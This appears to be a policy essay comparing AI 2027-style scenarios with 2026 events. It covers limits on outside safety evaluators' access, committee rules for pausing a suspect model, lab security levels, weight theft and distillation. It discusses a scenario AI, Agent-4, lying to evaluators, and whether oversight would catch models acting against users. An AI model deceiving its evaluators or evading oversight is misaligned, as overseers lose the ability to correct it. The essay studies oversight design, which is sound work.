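- Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell well short of this. Only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any serious conversation, which would deter most whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that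 the industry has no standards for such work yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

By early December, the limits were also a problem for Apollo. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users, or whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

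### What officials on a committee would know

A seat on a joint committee gives a government little control if the company writes all the briefings, or if the evidence comes from the model under suspicion, as in AI 2027's race ending. The US government's own testers might have difficulty providing independent evidence. Mueller reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop its similar work while they set up the new review of models.

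METR's review of an Anthropic report gives an idea of how much outsiders miss. The report, published in August, covered the risks of Anthropic's AIs automating research. METR read a private version and a good deal of unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the chance of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An official with only the public report would have found it hard to raise that possibility, let alone argue for it against the company's experts.

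A government could get access to the redacted evidence fairly easily. Anthropic removed it to keep it from competitors, and that reason doesn't apply to officials with security clearances. The contract that sets up a committee could require evaluators to give its government members the full report on the same day the company's members get it. It could also let the government members speak to any employee without telling management.

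Even full access would not make the decision easy. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Officials may therefore have to vote without knowing whether a model is dangerous.

### A few people beyond the reach of voters

A joint committee also puts enormous power in very few hands, and better information does not change that. A summary of AI 2027 labels even the happier ending a "Committee Takeover", and warns that the company leaders and defence officials who decide whether to slow down stand to lose a great deal of power if they do. The public is months behind on what the best models can do, and as AIs speed up research, it misses more progress in those months.

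A supporter of joint control can answer that the present arrangement concentrates power even more. A lab's chief executive and directors now make most of these decisions alone, and voters cannot remove them. Joint control would give a say to at least some officials who answer to an elected president.

But those officials might all answer to the same person. If a president can dismiss five members of a committee of ten, he needs only one vote from the company's side to get a majority. The chief executive wants contracts and permits from him, so he may not find that vote hard to get. The golden share in US Steel has a similar weakness. The company's charter gives the share's rights to Trump by name while he is in office, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards.

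Congress could set up an agency instead. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before companies could deploy them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Officials could demand a model's weights and training data, and would report to Congress every year. A company that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. OpenAI takes in about $137 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 1% of its revenue. Still, unlike a committee that exists only by contract, an agency of this kind would give legislators a record to examine and a budget to cut.

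### A split vote on a suspect model

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed list of safeguards. The list was written for a project under direct government control, but most of it would also suit a joint committee. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. They would send urgent warnings through a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

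Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting both technical staff and leaders pause the project in an emergency. Worried employees could object anonymously through a representative, and someone would have to resolve the objection. Before each new stage, the developers would have to make the case that continuing was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over important decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more access.

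The vote on Agent-4 in AI 2027 makes a good test. Suppose that the committee has five members from the company and five officials. The evidence against the model is worrying but circumstantial. Four company members and two officials want to keep using it, mostly for fear of China, and the other four members want to pause. The same ten opinions lead to different results under different rules:

| Rule | What happens to the model |
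|---|---|
| A simple majority decides | It keeps running |
| Continuing takes seven votes | It stops until one more member changes sides |
| Continuing takes a majority of the officials | It stops |
| The president alone holds a veto | It stops only if he fears the model more than he fears China |
| Staff can pause it, and a simple majority can restart it | It stops for a few days |
| A separate expert board decides | It depends on what evidence the board can see |

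An emergency pause by the staff achieves little if six people can undo it at the next meeting. The burden of proof matters much more. In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's executives win the argument because nobody can show that Agent-4 is dangerous. If the executives had to show that it was safe, the same circumstantial evidence would count against them.

A high bar for continuing would also let four members hold up the project indefinitely over a false alarm, or threaten to do so to bargain for something else. A time limit would help. For example, any four members could be allowed to stop a model for two weeks while outside evaluators question isolated copies of it, which is how the researchers in the slowdown ending catch Agent-4 lying. OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent at that point, so the pause would use up about a quarter of its lead. That is a significant loss, but one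 that a frightened official could still accept.

Somebody also has to carry out the decision. If OpenBrain's engineers quietly left Agent-4 running after a vote to stop it, the government could sue or cancel the contract, but by cancelling it would lose access to the best model in the world. A board with legal authority from Congress could impose penalties, though it would still need its own people in the data centre to check that the model was off.

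## Would a rival state steal the leading model, and what would the home government do then?

Most of the scenarios assume that the leading lab will need government protection from foreign spies, one of the few kinds of government help that become more valuable as the lab pulls ahead. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2, which gives the White House a reason to put its own people inside OpenBrain. The theft also keeps DeepCent so close behind that OpenBrain never feels able to stop development.

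Without the theft, the October vote on Agent-4 might have gone differently. DeepCent was about six months behind in mid-2026, and OpenBrain's AIs were already speeding up its research, so the gap would probably have grown. With a lead of six months or more, the committee could have spent several weeks investigating Agent-4 without much risk of losing first place.

### Weights, secrets and answers

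A rival can copy a lab's model weights, learn its research secrets, or train its own model on the answers that the lab's model gives to customers. Labs routinely use this last method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a thief can use stolen weights immediately, running and adapting the model without further research. The AI Futures Project estimates that Agent-1's weights alone would make China's AI research almost 50% faster.

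But a thief also needs chips to run the model. In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, much of it in older chips, and after the theft DeepCent struggles to get Agent-2 running efficiently. A country with half as many chips can run at most half as many copies, but it would still get more than half the benefit because each extra copy helps less than the one before. In the story, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 make OpenBrain's research only four times faster.

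Stolen weights also go out of date. OpenBrain builds Agent-3 the month after China steals Agent-2. China's leaders foresee this problem and expect to get only one chance at the weights, so they debate whether to steal Agent-1 at once or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain improving its security first.

Stolen research secrets have a slower but longer-lasting effect, because a better training method improves every model the thief builds afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, stealing everything a lab had learned in the past six months would help a rival as much as having 1.7 times as many chips.

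A lab's secrets become much more valuable once AIs do its research. If AIs triple the speed of research, as Agent-2 does, the lab makes 18 months of ordinary progress in six months. Stealing that progress would be like having nearly five times as many chips, which would more than make up for DeepCent's disadvantage against OpenBrain. The fivefold estimate is an upper limit, because some of any lab's methods are already public and others would not suit the thief's equipment.

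The thief also needs data, engineers and enough computing power to train a model. In AI 2027, Russian spies regularly steal secrets from American AI companies, but the secrets do Russia little good because it has no notable AGI project of its own. It could still sell them to a country that has one.

Distillation is cheaper and much less risky than either kind of theft, but it works only on models that outsiders can use. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for itself, so China could not have copied it by distillation. If real labs also keep their best models in-house, foreign companies will have less to distil and their governments will have more reason to steal the weights.

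| What the rival takes | Where it appears | Value to a country short of chips | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | AI 2027 and its three-lab sequel; "Arms race"; Intelligence Rising | Immediate, but it can run fewer copies | No known theft from a leading lab by a state |
| Research secrets | Situational Awareness; AI 2027; Intelligence Rising | Gets more from every chip, for several generations of models | One conviction, for secrets about chips and data centres |
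| A model's answers | Not important to the plot of AI 2027 or "Arms race" | A cheaper imitation of a model already on sale | Accusations against six Chinese companies |

### How well guarded are the labs?

AI 2027 measures OpenBrain's defences using the five security levels (SLs) that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to a stronger kind of attacker than the one below.

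| Level | Whom a lab at this level could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who put little effort into any one target |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the states that are best at hacking |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

OpenBrain is at security level 2 (SL2) in early 2026, which is typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 staff. It reaches SL3 by the middle of the year, but its protection against states is still "barely on the horizon". Stealing the weights is a top priority for Chinese intelligence, and only SL5 is meant to stop that kind of attack.

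Real labs don't publish which security level they meet, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic's 2025 protections seem closest to SL3, since they were not required to stop a state that targeted the company. The top level, SL5, is still a long way off. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out what a data centre would need to reach it, was only in its first revision in 2026.

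Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have extended the scale to research secrets, with help from 20 experts in AI and security. Secrets are harder to guard than weights because they exist in documents, code and people's heads. The experts thought even weak attackers had a good chance of getting them through people, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference.

To protect its secrets at the top two security levels, a lab might need isolated buildings, government-standard background checks, and limits on its researchers' travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these measures may be impossible without the government's help. This is a good reason to expect a leading lab to have officials inside it eventually, since a company can't run security clearances or track foreign spies by itself.

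But the same reasoning applies before a theft, and the government's help could be limited. A company might decide that spies mainly want its weights and protect those at level four, while leaving its secrets at level two. Officials could then guard the servers without interfering much in the researchers' daily work.

### What is known to have been stolen

No theft of a leading lab's weights by a foreign state appears to have become public. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a lab might not notice a theft, and a government that knew of one might keep it secret, as American officials do in "Arms race". Suppose we thought the chance of such a theft was 20% before considering the lack of news. If labs notice half of all thefts and the public hears about half of those, three out of four stay hidden, so the lack of news should lower our estimate only to about 16%.

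The best-documented case of AI espionage is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

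Ding's secrets concerned how to make chips and get more out of them, which would help a country short of chips, but they would not have given anyone a working model.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria left the trade-secret convictions in place but threw out all seven espionage counts, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

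Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The Wire China notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anyone. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year less a day in prison, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026). Ding is appealing.

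The only conviction of this kind was of an ambitious employee who wanted to start a company. He had applied to a Shanghai talent programme and promised to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure, so the Chinese state might well have benefited. But nobody has shown that it sent him, whereas the scenarios depict operations that a state plans and directs.

There is evidence of far more copying through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or 1% of the total. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half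 its traffic to it within a day.

The US government made broader accusations on 8 September. Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training, saying it left out the cost of data taken from American models.

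These are accusations by competitors and a rival government, and a court might not accept all of them. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, because it has long supported export controls on chips. But it says it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and the agencies listed which American models each company had copied.

It is less clear how much distillation makes up for a shortage of chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that distillation could undercut American export controls by letting Chinese developers build on the capabilities of American models. Anthropic replies that copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips. Moonshot's own plans also suggest that distillation cannot fully replace chips. The company expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all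 access to computers overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### What Washington did about it

Aschenbrenner expects the discovery of Chinese spies to push Washington into action. Prosecutors announced such a discovery when they charged Ding in March 2024, but Washington handled it as an ordinary crime. Ding was sentenced almost two and a half years after the indictment. Google, which cooperated with the investigation, kept full control of its own security.

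In October 2026 the State Department added sanctions against five Chinese entities connected with Ding, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). They were the company he had founded, an investment firm called MiraclePlus, and three partnerships connected to that firm. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The State Department acted under a January 2023 law on trade secret theft, which it had first used in February 2026 against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

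The government has been more cautious with larger Chinese companies. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese AI company on the list for distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its products to make Claude's reasoning harder to copy.

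Congress has done more about the labs' own security. Kraus notes that the defence act of December 2025 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. The act also requires the Pentagon to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it uses, which will become requirements in the relevant contracts, and bars DeepSeek's models from the Pentagon.

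In AI 2027, the government also begins by putting security terms in a contract, though in reality Congress ordered such terms more than a year earlier than the story has them.

As far as is publicly known, none of these measures has put an official to work inside a lab. The US government did increase its control over a lab in June 2026, when it restricted two of Anthropic's models, but not because of theft.

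Supporters of the scenarios can fairly object that the scenarios' trigger, a foreign state stealing the weights of an unreleased model, has not occurred. Ding took descriptions of chips, and the Chinese companies copied answers from models already on sale. Stolen weights would alarm officials much more, especially if they had just seen the model hack into their networks in a test. The real cases are therefore better evidence about the theft of research secrets than of weights.

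After a serious theft, officials would still have to decide which labs to protect. Several American companies have models of similar capability, so if officials guarded only one company, a thief could steal a model almost as good from another. Sending staff to all of them, as the White House does in the three-lab scenario, would take many people who have security clearances and know AI, and the labs are trying to hire the same people.

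Government control might not stop the spies either. The army ran the Manhattan Project behind fences and censored its scientists' letters, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. The Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949. Fuchs needed to know the secrets to do his job, as would many researchers at an AI lab.

### Retaliation or restraint?

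In AI 2027, cyberattacks and troop movements follow the theft. States have not typically responded to spying this way, and nearly all of them spy themselves.

In 2015, American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had taken the records of about 22 million people from the government's personnel office, including background checks on people with security clearances. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". The United States took no military action. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies.

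The response to the atomic spies was also restrained, although the stakes were much higher. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, and a British court sent him to prison. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb that January, mainly because of the test. He tried to regain the lead rather than attack the Soviet programme.

A stolen AI model differs from both cases because the thief could use it sooner. The Soviet Union needed four years to turn Fuchs's information into a bomb, but China could use Agent-2 to attack American networks as soon as it had enough copies running. An American president might think he had only days to prevent that, which would leave little time for indictments and sanctions.

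The United States has also sabotaged a foreign programme it feared. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of the machines that Iran was using to enrich uranium. The motive was concern about how close Iran might be to a bomb, not a theft from an American laboratory. An American president might similarly order attacks on DeepCent if he thought it was close to a dangerous model, whether it had stolen the technology or developed it alone. A theft makes sabotage more likely mainly because it helps DeepCent get close to such a model sooner.

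Intelligence Rising suggests that losing may be another cause of violence. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, the bloc that turned to force late in the game was often the one that was behind. If real states behaved this way, a successful theft could reduce the danger of war for a while, because the country that was behind would no longer expect to lose. But the country that had been ahead would then have more reason to worry.

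Retaliation can't get stolen weights back. It can discourage another theft or slow the thief down, though the slowdown in AI 2027 is slight. An adviser who expected that result would probably recommend tighter chip controls before cyberattacks, because chip controls carry less risk of war, Washington already uses them, and they limit how many copies of a stolen model the thief can run.
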